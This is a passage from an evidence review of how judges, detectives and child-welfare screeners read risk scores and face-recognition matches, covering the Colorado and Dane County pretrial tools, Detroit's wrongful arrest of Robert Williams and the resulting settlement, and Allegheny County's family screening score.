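The same manual contains a fairly good remedy. It includes a sentence for staff to use in court, which says that the defendant's score is consistent with those of other Colorado defendants whose average public safety rate was X% and average court appearance rate was Y%. This wording makes clear that both rates describe a group, and it omits the category. A judge who hears "58%" and "51%" has what she needs to avoid the wrong guess, although she would still have to ask what counts as a failure.

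She would also have to trust that staff added up the points correctly, and the manual contradicts itself on how to do this. Its points table gives 0 points if staff don't know whether the defendant has been to jail or prison, but under its scoring tips "unknown" counts as "yes", which adds 4 points for jail and 10 for prison. A defendant with 37 points from the other items would be in category 2 under the table and category 4 under the tips. The public safety rate reported to the judge would then be 80% under the table but 58% under the tips, however clearly it was worded.

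The Colorado failure rates come from 1,315 cases, the same data the developers used to build the tool (Stanford Law School, 2019), and rates from such data tend to make a tool look more accurate than it is. The developers set the category boundaries by the "natural breaks" method, which looks for gaps between clusters of scores (Stanford Law School, 2019), so a boundary may not match any level of risk that matters to a judge. Researchers later checked the tool on Colorado cases and found that it still predicted outcomes but that different categories and risk factors could improve it, according to a summary by Adams County (2024). Colorado then piloted a revised version. By 2020 the manual's publisher had turned against such tools, and in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) it called their predictions "really very weak guesses about the future".

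### How court staff turn labels into percentages

The Partnership on AI's worry about wrong guesses is reasonable, but it doesn't show what court staff actually guess. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) surveyed 309 people who work in US juvenile courts, of whom 79% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. Participants read about Michael, a 15-year-old whose first arrest was for simple assault and whom a risk assessment had rated as low, moderate, high or very high risk. They then estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year. Later they gave estimates for a youth knowing only the risk category.

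| Category | Average estimate for Michael | Average estimate for a youth known only by category |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% |
| High | 51% | 61% |
| Very high | 55% | 73% |

The average estimates rise in the right order, but individual estimates varied widely, from 0% to 50% for Michael as a low-risk youth and from 0% to 90% for high-risk youths. Two officials could read the same label in the same report and infer very different risks. Probation staff also gave higher estimates than judges for moderate-risk youths (38% against 33%) and high-risk youths (61% against 56%), so a label may suggest more danger to the officer who writes the report than to the judge who reads it.

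Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong because, as McPhee and colleagues point out, published research does not give the probability of reoffending for each category of the tools these courts use. Yet 33 participants said their local reports gave this probability as a percentage, and 18 of them worked in states where the figure doesn't exist. The researchers suspect these people had mistaken a percentile for a probability.

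The study gives less clear evidence of how the misreadings affect young people. Participants next read that Michael had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they were to send him to a residential facility. His risk category made no significant difference to their answers. Participants who thought him more likely to reoffend were also more likely to choose placement, by about 2 percentage points for every 10 points in their estimate. But the researchers had not assigned those estimates at random, and stricter officials might give higher answers to both questions. On average, participants put the chance of revoking his probation at only about 10%, which left little room for a label to change their decisions.

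McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed questions about basic facts of the case. Of these, 123 people, nearly a quarter of everyone who took part, had failed the question about Michael's risk level, though some may have skipped it. This may be as important for anyone designing a report. Even the attentive participants who remained disagreed this much.

Guidance can avoid this problem by addressing how people use a label rather than what it means. In a bench card (a short checklist for judges), the National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ, 2025) tells judges not to assume that every high-risk youth needs placement. Judges can follow this instruction without knowing any percentages, but it doesn't help them identify the high-risk youths who do need placement.

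### Success or failure, one figure or a range

When a rate is available, it can be framed as a success ("58% had no new charges") or a failure ("42% had new charges"), and given as a probability ("58%") or a frequency ("58 out of 100"). In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) tested whether such choices matter to people who work in bail courts. A sample of 246 read vignettes that varied the framing, the format, the level of risk (low or high) and the race of the person charged (Black or white). They then recommended release with or without conditions.

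Neither framing nor format affected the recommendations, overall or by race. Participants were more likely to recommend conditions for high-risk white defendants than for low-risk ones, but they made no such distinction among Black defendants. If that pattern holds in real courts, it is a bigger problem than any choice of wording, because even a perfectly clear score would affect people differently by race.

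The experiment did not detect an effect of wording, but it may have missed one. If each participant read one vignette, the comparison between success and failure wording had about 123 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of roughly 18 percentage points or more. A smaller effect could still matter across thousands of hearings. The experiment also compared numbers only with other numbers, so it is not evidence against replacing a bare "high" with a rate, the change that the Colorado and juvenile-court evidence would suggest.

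Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested a different change with 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Some saw a single probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others saw a range of 30% to 50%. The presentation did not affect their decisions or, according to Rodriguez's summary, how risky they thought the person was. When participants explained their reasoning, they either interpreted the figure in their own way or used their own risk criteria.

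Even when risk is given as a number, such as 40%, readers still have to decide whether that is high, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have reasons to decide differently. With a matrix, they don't have to make that judgement, which is perhaps the best argument for having one.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers have tested whether a score and a recommendation together improve real decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the design. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, which made the assignment practically random. Every judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family. The assignment ran for 30 months between 2017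 and 2019.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In each case, the judge could release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. They calculated the PSA recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The percentages below are calculated from their case counts.

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
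|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, or in about one more case in 18. They used cash bail as often as before, but slightly more often when the PSA recommended it and slightly less often when it didn't. Even when they saw that the PSA recommended cash bail, they imposed it only about half the time.

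Did the shift make the decisions more accurate? Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge released someone on a signature bond who then failed (missed court, for example), or imposed cash bail on someone who would have succeeded on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, because the person got cash bail. But it can be rewritten:

wrong cash bail = (share who would succeed on a signature bond) − (share who got one and succeeded)

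The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in the two groups, apart from chance. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's therefore cancels it, leaving only quantities that are in the court records.

The error rate was the same with and without the PSA, which is unsurprising given how few decisions changed. Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made for missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who didn't need it. So the judges who overrode the recommendation were not, on the whole, relying on it too little.

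The trial tested one county's matrix, which was of the older type. *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021), a set of slides by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research that Dane County hosts on its own website, advised replacing that type and removing money bail from any matrix. A recommendation to demand cash is an odd test of a prediction, because a defendant's risk of missing court doesn't show whether a deposit would reduce that risk. The newer guide cites a study in which counties with a matrix had higher court attendance and fewer new offences than counties without one. But counties that adopt a matrix may differ in other ways, such as how many reminders they send, so the Dane County result is stronger evidence of the effect of the document the judge sees.

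Studies of whole policies find somewhat larger effects on release. Lowder and colleagues summarise several in which courts that introduced a risk tool released more people without requiring money bail, though the effect varied considerably in size and did not always last. One of them, a 2018 study of a Texas policy by Sloan and colleagues, also found a small rise in rearrests for non-violent offences. Introducing a policy also signals to judges and staff that the court now wants more people released, and these studies cannot separate the effect of that signal from the effect of the scores.

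### Why judges follow some scores and discount others

In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with risk tools' recommendations. This is weak evidence that the tools influence judges, because judges in Dane County who had not seen the recommendation still matched it in 70% of cases.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges about when they use the scores. One found a score useful when it was very high or very low but not in the middle. Another relied on it most when he had no time to read the file, which is also when he was least able to notice if it was wrong. A third dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because it came from a long but old criminal record. In court, Esthappan watched the same judge detain a low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with an extended magazine,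 which the tool did not take into account.

Those last two overrides are at least reasonable in form, since the judge could point to something the score had missed or overweighted. Other uses of the scores had little to do with the information they provided. One judge admitted citing a favourable score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Judges also feared news coverage of a released defendant hurting someone, but faced no comparable coverage when a low-risk person stayed in jail. Esthappan concludes that they invoked scores when it was politically convenient and otherwise set them aside. Other research that Esthappan cites fits this account. In one study, judges became more likely to override the scores with harsher decisions after a released defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime.

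Rewording a score will not affect a judge who understands it but ignores it for other reasons. This may partly explain why the vignette experiments found so little effect.

### Which requirements the evidence supports

The Partnership on AI wants risk tools to produce predictions that are easy to interpret, give confidence estimates with them, and come with training for all users. The evidence for these three measures is uneven.

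The case for interpretable predictions describes the problem well. Court staff attach very different percentages to the same label, and the Colorado and federal categories don't mean what a reader would guess. Printing the rate beside the category would give everyone the same figure at almost no cost, if someone has measured that rate locally. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research warns in its *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) that the performance of these tools varies widely with how they are built and where courts use them. No one has shown that printing the rate would also change decisions, and the two experiments on wording give little reason to expect much change.

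Confidence estimates have weaker support. The Partnership suggested studying how error bands affect judges' willingness to follow a prediction. The experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues came close to testing this and found no effect. A range is also easy to misunderstand. If Colorado's 58% came from 100 people in category 4, the true rate for such people could plausibly lie between 48% and 68%. With 1,000 people the range would shrink to 55% to 61%, but a judge would be hardly any surer whether a particular defendant will get into trouble. A county can use a confidence range to judge how far to trust its own table, so the range should probably go to the people who design the matrix.

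Almost everyone recommends training, including McPhee and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues, and Policy Research Associates, the institute behind the experiment with 246 court staff, but none of their experiments tested it. In *Requirement 6*, Partnership on AI gives a sensible syllabus, covering error rates, the interpretation of scores, confidence intervals and how to challenge a classification, but concedes that more research is needed to determine what training would work. Researchers should probably test judges again a year or so after the course. In Kentucky, according to a study that Esthappan cites, judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply at first, then fell just as sharply when official support for the tool waned.

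## Police face-recognition results marked as leads, not identifications

Detectives use face recognition to suggest who an unknown person in a photograph might be, whereas bail judges get a score for a known defendant. US police agencies commonly label the result as an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. This instruction is clearer than the Wisconsin advisement because it rules out a specific action, but officers who received it have still arrested innocent people.

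### What a face search returns

An examiner starts with a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of faces in a database. It usually returns a list of possible matches, ranked by a score for how closely each resembles the probe. This description comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

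The detective may see much less than the full list. In Michigan, an examiner compares faces by eye after the search and sends the detective a report with one "viable candidate", according to the Michigan State Police's *Facial Recognition FAQ*. Williams's report included no score and none of the other candidates. A detective could easily mistake a single name for an identification, whereas a list of twenty faces would make it obvious that most are wrong.

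Scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match for a man who had sold a stolen car. A similarity score measures how alike two photographs are under one program's method, not the chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on how many strangers would score as high and on whether the database contains the culprit.

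In 2016, Michigan's database held 4 million mug shots and 41 million driver's licence and ID photos, according to The Perpetual Line-Up (2016). Suppose, for simplicity, that each photo shows a different person, and that one in a million photos of other people (a made-up rate) would score 85 or more against a particular probe image.

| Photographs searched | Strangers scoring 85 or more | Chance that a random candidate with such a score is the culprit, if the culprit also reaches 85 | Same chance if the culprit is not in the database |
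|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million mug shots | About 4 | 1 in 5 | 0 |
| All 45 million | About 45 | 1 in 46 | 0 |

The score is 85 in every row. A larger database has the advantage of being more likely to include the culprit. But if the culprit is missing, any match is an innocent person, and the best match from 45 million photographs will probably look more like the culprit, and so be more convincing, than the best match from 4 million.

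The rate of lookalikes also varies with the photograph and the person. Blur, poor light and an angled face make false matches more likely. The ACLU's complaint cites a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found far more false matches for West African, East African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, with rates differing by up to a factor of 100 between countries. If the rate in the example were ten times higher, the mug shots would contain about 40 lookalikes instead of 4.

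Published accuracy figures can add to the confusion. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* describes a trial in Western Australia in which police scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned, but an officer responding to an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.8%. The trial used a live system for spotting people, so its error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of searches for an unknown suspect in a blurry still. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, remarked that such searches would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used the technology by itself, but his estimate did not come from a validation study.

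### The wording of the notice

The Michigan State Police stated in capital letters on Williams's report that the document was "not a positive identification". They called it "an investigative lead only" and wrote that "further investigation is needed to develop probable cause to arrest". Probable cause, which US police need for an arrest, means enough facts to make it reasonable to believe that the person committed a crime. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* confirms that the warning was in bold at the top of the report.

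Detroit's current notice, which the city agreed to in a settlement with Williams, is longer. The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The notice states that a result "is not to be considered a positive identification of any subject" and that detectives must establish any connection to the crime through independent investigation. It also states that errors increase as image quality falls, and that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database. Detectives who remember this last point are unlikely to mistake a similarity score for a probability.

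Examiners must also report facts about the particular search. They must provide the original probe image, a list of any edits and any features that make the result less reliable, and the date of the matching photograph. They must also say how many other photographs of the same person the database contains and when each was taken. This would have been useful in Williams's case, because the search matched his expired driver's licence photo, while his newer one, also on file with the state, did not come up as a likely match. That was a reason to doubt this particular lead, and the Wisconsin advisement lacked this kind of information.

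The printed notice does not mention race. Detroit's detectives have to learn in training that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin.

### How Detroit police arrested Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security footage was dim, and his cap hid part of his face. Police did nothing with the case for five months, then sent a still to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search led to Williams.

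Detective Donald Bussa took over in May 2019. He put Williams's current licence photo in a set of six and tried to show the set to people who had been in the store. When that failed, he arranged a line-up for a security contractor who had not been there but had watched the footage. Another detective had told her about the match. While both detectives stood nearby, she compared a still from the video with the six photographs and picked Williams.

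Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had picked Williams. He left out that she had not witnessed the theft and that the probe image was poor. A sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and jailed him for about 30 hours. The officers who questioned him realised they had the wrong man when Williams held the still next to his face.

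This account comes from the plaintiff, but Detroit officials confirmed much of it at a public meeting in July 2020. Craig called the detective's work "sloppy" and the image "blurry", and officials acknowledged that the warrant request had concealed that the contractor had not been in the store.

Bussa had handled another case in much the same way. A search pointed to Michael Oliver, the report carried a similar notice, and a witness picked Oliver from a photo line-up. The suspect's arms in the original video had no tattoos, but Oliver's were covered in them. Oliver spent three days in custody.

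Craig and his deputy said that a policy the department adopted in September 2019 would have prevented Williams's arrest. The policy restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and required a second examiner and a supervisor to review each lead. But in 2023 Detroit police wrongly arrested a third person, Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) notes that the perpetrator had not been visibly pregnant.

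### Arrests in other departments

In January 2025, The Washington Post published a review of 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments gave enough detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence. In most cases this contradicted the department's own policy, according to the reporters' summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. The figure of "nearly two-thirds" is the share of these 23 departments that made at least one such arrest, not the share of arrests that lacked independent evidence.

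More cases emerged in 2026. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, even though he lived 400 miles from Jacksonville and his time cards showed that he was at work when the suspect sold the car. Besides the face-recognition match, the only investigative step *Reason* identified was a photo line-up for the buyer and his brother. In Fargo, North Dakota, a detective apparently relied on a match and a comparison with Angela Lipps's social media and licence photos. She spent at least four months in jail, although bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud (Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*).

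In one Jacksonville case, the software found the right face. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Florida Trib, 2026) reports that deputies accused a man named Nick of soliciting a child online. The photographs showed Nick, but someone else had taken them from the internet to impersonate him. A warning about lookalikes would not have helped the deputies, who needed to ask whether the man in the photographs had sent the messages.

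Courts may now give officers a stronger reason to corroborate matches. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss a suit against a detective in Florence but did not decide whether the detective was liable. According to the complaint, the detective's department already treated matches only as leads.

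### Why the notices did not prevent these arrests

Bussa's actions suggest that he knew a match was not enough for an arrest. He spent weeks looking for someone to view a line-up, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought he already had grounds. The notice on Williams's report was also hard to miss. The simplest explanation, that nobody read it, therefore seems less likely, although Bussa had received no training on face recognition and Detroit officers could confirm that they had "read" a new policy by ticking a box on a computer.

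He may have read the notice and found that it required nothing specific. It told him to investigate further but not what evidence would be enough, and a line-up is further investigation. Nobody with relevant experience checked the result before it went to prosecutors. The Post's findings also fit this explanation, since most of those departments' policies required corroboration and officers made arrests without it. In Reno, Nevada, an officer asked for guidance when a casino's system gave a supposed 100 percent match for a man whose identification showed another name. His sergeant told him to make the arrest (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*). Reno had no policy on such matches, so the case is evidence about the lack of rules rather than about notices.

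In the Detroit cases, the line-up seems to have done the most damage, because it looked like independent confirmation of the search result. A search picks out people who resemble the culprit, and a witness then picks the photograph that most resembles the culprit, so both can select the same innocent person for the same reason. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, called this "a rigged lineup".

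The effect can be large. Suppose a match leaves a 20% chance that the candidate is guilty, as in the mug-shot example, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 60%:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the chance rises only to 23%:

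0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23

A detective who doesn't know this will treat both picks as equally strong evidence. Williams's line-up was even weaker evidence because the contractor had seen only the footage, so she was repeating the software's comparison with a different photograph of the same man.

Automation bias may have played a part, but even a detective who distrusted the software could follow the notice as written and still arrest the wrong person. The Eurasia Review article proposes a better test, which is to ask what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion, and in Williams's case there was none.

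### What the Detroit settlement requires

The June 2024 settlement deals with all three problems. Detroit did not admit liability but paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

Detectives may no longer request a warrant or make an arrest based on a match and a line-up alone. They need additional independent evidence, and the lead form lists examples to tick, such as DNA, fingerprints or phone records. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. The detective must also attach the lead report, with its notice, to any warrant request, so that whoever decides on it can read the notice too.

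A match alone no longer justifies holding a line-up. A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect, and only people who saw the culprit in person may view the photographs. An officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. The rules also ban using photographs from a face search in the line-up, but that ban alone would not have protected Williams, because Bussa used his current licence photo and the search had returned an expired one.

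Training covers how a search works, what makes a probe image unreliable, and how to read the lead report. Detectives must affirm that they have completed it before requesting a search, and examiners must reject requests without that affirmation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the agreement until June 2028. If wrongful arrests fall, it will be hard to tell how much the training contributed, because the city introduced it alongside rules that block the same mistakes.

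### What known failures cannot show

Reason reports that the ACLU has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad matches. The true number may be much higher. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software, and a defendant who doesn't know about a match can't challenge it.

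Cases where the notice works are even harder to count, because when a detective reads it, checks an alibi and drops the lead, no arrest, lawsuit or news story follows. The known cases therefore show that a notice can fail, but not how often it does.

The ACLU of Maryland argues that notices marking matches as leads are ineffective without clearer rules, because police had received one in most known wrongful arrests. But most wrongful arrests could follow a notice even if the notices worked fairly well. For example, if 1,900 of 2,000 wrong matches carried a notice, and the notice halved the chance of an arrest from 10% to 5%, police would wrongly arrest 95 people after a notice and 10 without one. About 90% of the wrongful arrests would then follow a notice, even though the notices had prevented another 95.

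Researchers could measure the notice's effect by giving investigators the same case files with and without it, as Engel and Grgić-Hlača did with the court's warning. Police records could also help. The settlement requires Detroit to audit every arrest and warrant from 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face-recognition lead, and to record whether independent evidence supported it. The audit would show what share had such support, but it leaves out the leads that detectives checked and dropped. Detroit's weekly reports must include the number of searches and leads, but are not required to include the number of leads that turned out to be wrong.

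## How child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County read a risk score

Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have far more information than the Detroit detectives did. When someone reports a concern about a child, a screener questions the caller and then looks the family up in county and court records. Before the county introduced a risk score, this took 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned. The screener then recommends either screening the call in, which means sending a caseworker to investigate, or screening it out. A supervisor approves or changes the recommendation.

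State law requires an investigation when the allegation is physical or sexual abuse. Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, about four referrals in five, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. The county uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for these referrals.

### One number for a whole family

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records on the people named in a call to produce a score from 1 to 20. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe the second version, which the county introduced in November 2018. This version estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home within two years. Each score covers 5% of child records, so a 20 means the estimated risk is in the top 5%.

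Each score covers 5% of child records. The screener sees only the highest score among the children on a call, so high scores are more common among calls than among child records. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records, but 24% of calls had a score in that range and a child aged 16 or under.

The first version was harder to interpret. It used two models, one for removal from home and one for another report after a screen-out, and displayed the higher score. A screener who saw a 15 couldn't tell which outcome it referred to. A high score for another report could simply reflect a custody dispute in which the parents kept calling. Only a removal score of 18 or above could trigger a "mandatory screen-in", so two families with scores of 19 could fall under different rules.

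In the second version of the tool, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number when a call scores 18 or more and involves a child aged 16 or under. The default is to investigate these calls, and a supervisor must justify any override in writing. A low-risk protocol recommends screening the call out. For all other calls, the screener sees the score on a bar running from green to red and has full discretion.

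These labels depend on policy as well as risk, much as those in the bail matrices do. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that scores of 10 to 14 count as "Medium". But since October 2019, the low-risk protocol has covered scores up to 12 if every child is at least seven. A family with a score of 12 is therefore labeled medium-risk if the youngest child is six and low-risk if the youngest is seven.

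The county's public explanation of the top scores is also misleading. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page says that allegations at the mandatory threshold "must be investigated", but supervisors can override this default and often do.

### Two meanings of "risk"

A screener has to decide whether a call justifies a visit to the family. The score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home over the next two years, and removal is itself only a proxy for harm. A score can therefore be a good prediction without settling whether to send someone. Suppose a neighbour reports that a toddler is alone in an apartment tonight, and the family has no history in county records. The score could well be low, but the screener should still send someone. Another family, with years of child-welfare and jail records, might score 19 when the complaint is about missed school.

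Before the launch, the county taught screeners how predictive models work, how to generate and interpret the score, and each step of the new procedure. Screeners also worked through case scenarios to practise deciding when to look for more data. Two months after the launch, Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 16 of the 21 screeners. All 16 had completed the training, and most felt at least somewhat prepared. When asked what had helped most, 36% chose the explanation of how the county would apply the model and 29% chose the scenarios. One screener thought a handout would have been enough.

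In a follow-up survey of 18 screeners, 94% said they understood what the score was predicting. Nobody tested whether they did, and colleagues had doubts. A member of the county's quality and analytics teams told the evaluators that the score is not about the current allegation, and that this "needs to be said often because people forget". Another wanted the training to distinguish two definitions of risk. Staff usually took the word to mean imminent danger of serious harm, but in the tool it referred to future reports or removals. The county had also just asked screeners to record their own rating of risk and safety for each call, so they encountered both meanings in the same task.

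Even the evaluators, Hornby Zeller Associates, seem to have misunderstood what the score includes. They explain that it takes account of the current allegation as well as the household's history, but according to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the first version did not use allegations as predictors. The second version does, so the reminder staff often needed, that the score does not reflect the allegation, is now only partly true. A guide to a score should therefore state which version it describes, and someone should be responsible for updating it.

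One screener complained that "the score frequently has nothing to do with what is actually going on". That is a fair description of the first version, but the screener saw it as a defect. Half of the 18 were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately, and 72% said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate. Some of that 72% had probably expected the score to measure present danger. Others may have been right, because a software fault was producing wrong scores at around that time.

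### What screeners did with wrong scores

Database queries were returning zeros for some facts about a family even though the county had them on record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen between August 2016 and December 2017. Most differences were small or zero. The "correct" score is the one the model should have displayed, though it may still have been a bad prediction. Their data cover 11,802 calls on which the screener had discretion, including calls from before the tool launched.

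| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Screeners investigated about twice as many of the families whose scores were too low. If they had followed only the number on the screen, the last two rows would be the same. They compensated less for scores that were too high, and a clear difference appeared only in the highest group. The 57% is not a rate of over-reliance, because a family whose correct score was 17 might well have needed a visit.

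The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Allegheny County says it does not share the score beyond call screening, so the investigations are a fairly independent check.

It is less clear that screeners noticed the errors. Calls that should have been mandatory screen-ins were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Screeners could have corrected for the errors, or they could have paid no attention to the score. In the follow-up survey, three of those who did not use the tool to inform their recommendation said they had made up their minds before running the score.

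De-Arteaga and colleagues have evidence against the second explanation. Among calls for which the correct score would make investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, and the researchers saw no policy change that could account for this. But other practices changed with the launch, which may partly explain the rise. For example, screeners took over the initial recommendation from supervisors, and the county changed which calls required a preliminary visit.

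The recalculated scores may also reflect information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator is. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

Still, the wrong scores seem to have done less damage here than the wrong suggestions did in the mammography experiment. One reason is that the fault affected facts that screeners could look up. If the software missed a family's earlier reports, the screener could find them in the county's records. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists could check the mammograms too. The screeners also had the caller's account, which the first version of the model did not use, and they had learned to make these decisions without a score.

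De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well as those hired before it. Ten years later, many of the county's screeners have presumably never worked without the tool. The researchers suggest that such staff might need training in how to use the other sources of data, but are unsure whether showing screeners the facts behind each score would have helped. Screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

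### The default changed more than the number did

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared decisions made before the first version with decisions made under the second version, from October 2019. The table shows the share of cases that screeners and supervisors sent for investigation, adjusted for differences between the families.

| Category | Default | Before the tool | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
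| Low-risk protocol | Screen out | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Low | None | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Medium | None | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| High | None | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| High-risk protocol | Investigate | 55.8% | 77.2% |

The largest change by far came where the county had set a default for high scores. Where screeners saw a high score and nothing else, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The two periods are hard to compare because they are more than three years apart and the pandemic began during the second. Removals from home within six months also fell by a third, but they fell by the same proportion after abuse reports, which the tool doesn't screen, so the tool may not have caused the drop.

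Staff sometimes overrode the defaults. In the unadjusted figures, they screened out 18% of the high-risk protocol cases and investigated 19% of the low-risk ones. Of the 339 low-risk cases they investigated, about 54 led to services, and automatic screening would have missed those cases.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar pattern in transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm overemphasised history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. They did not object to algorithmic tools on principle.

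The effect on racial disparities depends on which children one compares. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the accompanying changes modestly narrowed differences between Black and white children. The adjusted gap in investigations fell from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points, although chance could explain that change. The unadjusted gap grew from 6.7 to 13.5 points. The adjusted figures compare children in the same risk category, so they leave out any disparity caused by one group getting high scores more often. Screeners may still make the gap smaller than the scores alone would. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) accompanies a paper by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues that makes this claim in its title.

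### Telling users what the model leaves out

The Allegheny evidence supports telling users which facts a score leaves out, because screeners often have those facts. A guide could usefully include several of the screeners' complaints, such as the score's inability to take account of services that were already improving a family's situation. The developers' report suggests another entry, because the second version of the score uses whether a person has ever received behavioural health services and how recently, but drops most of the more detailed information. A screener who knows what a parent's treatment was for, and whether it worked, can add information that the score lacks.

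A guide could also tell users which way to adjust, something the Wisconsin advisement mostly failed to do. For example, a family that has just moved to the county has few local records, so a low score is weak evidence that the children are safe.

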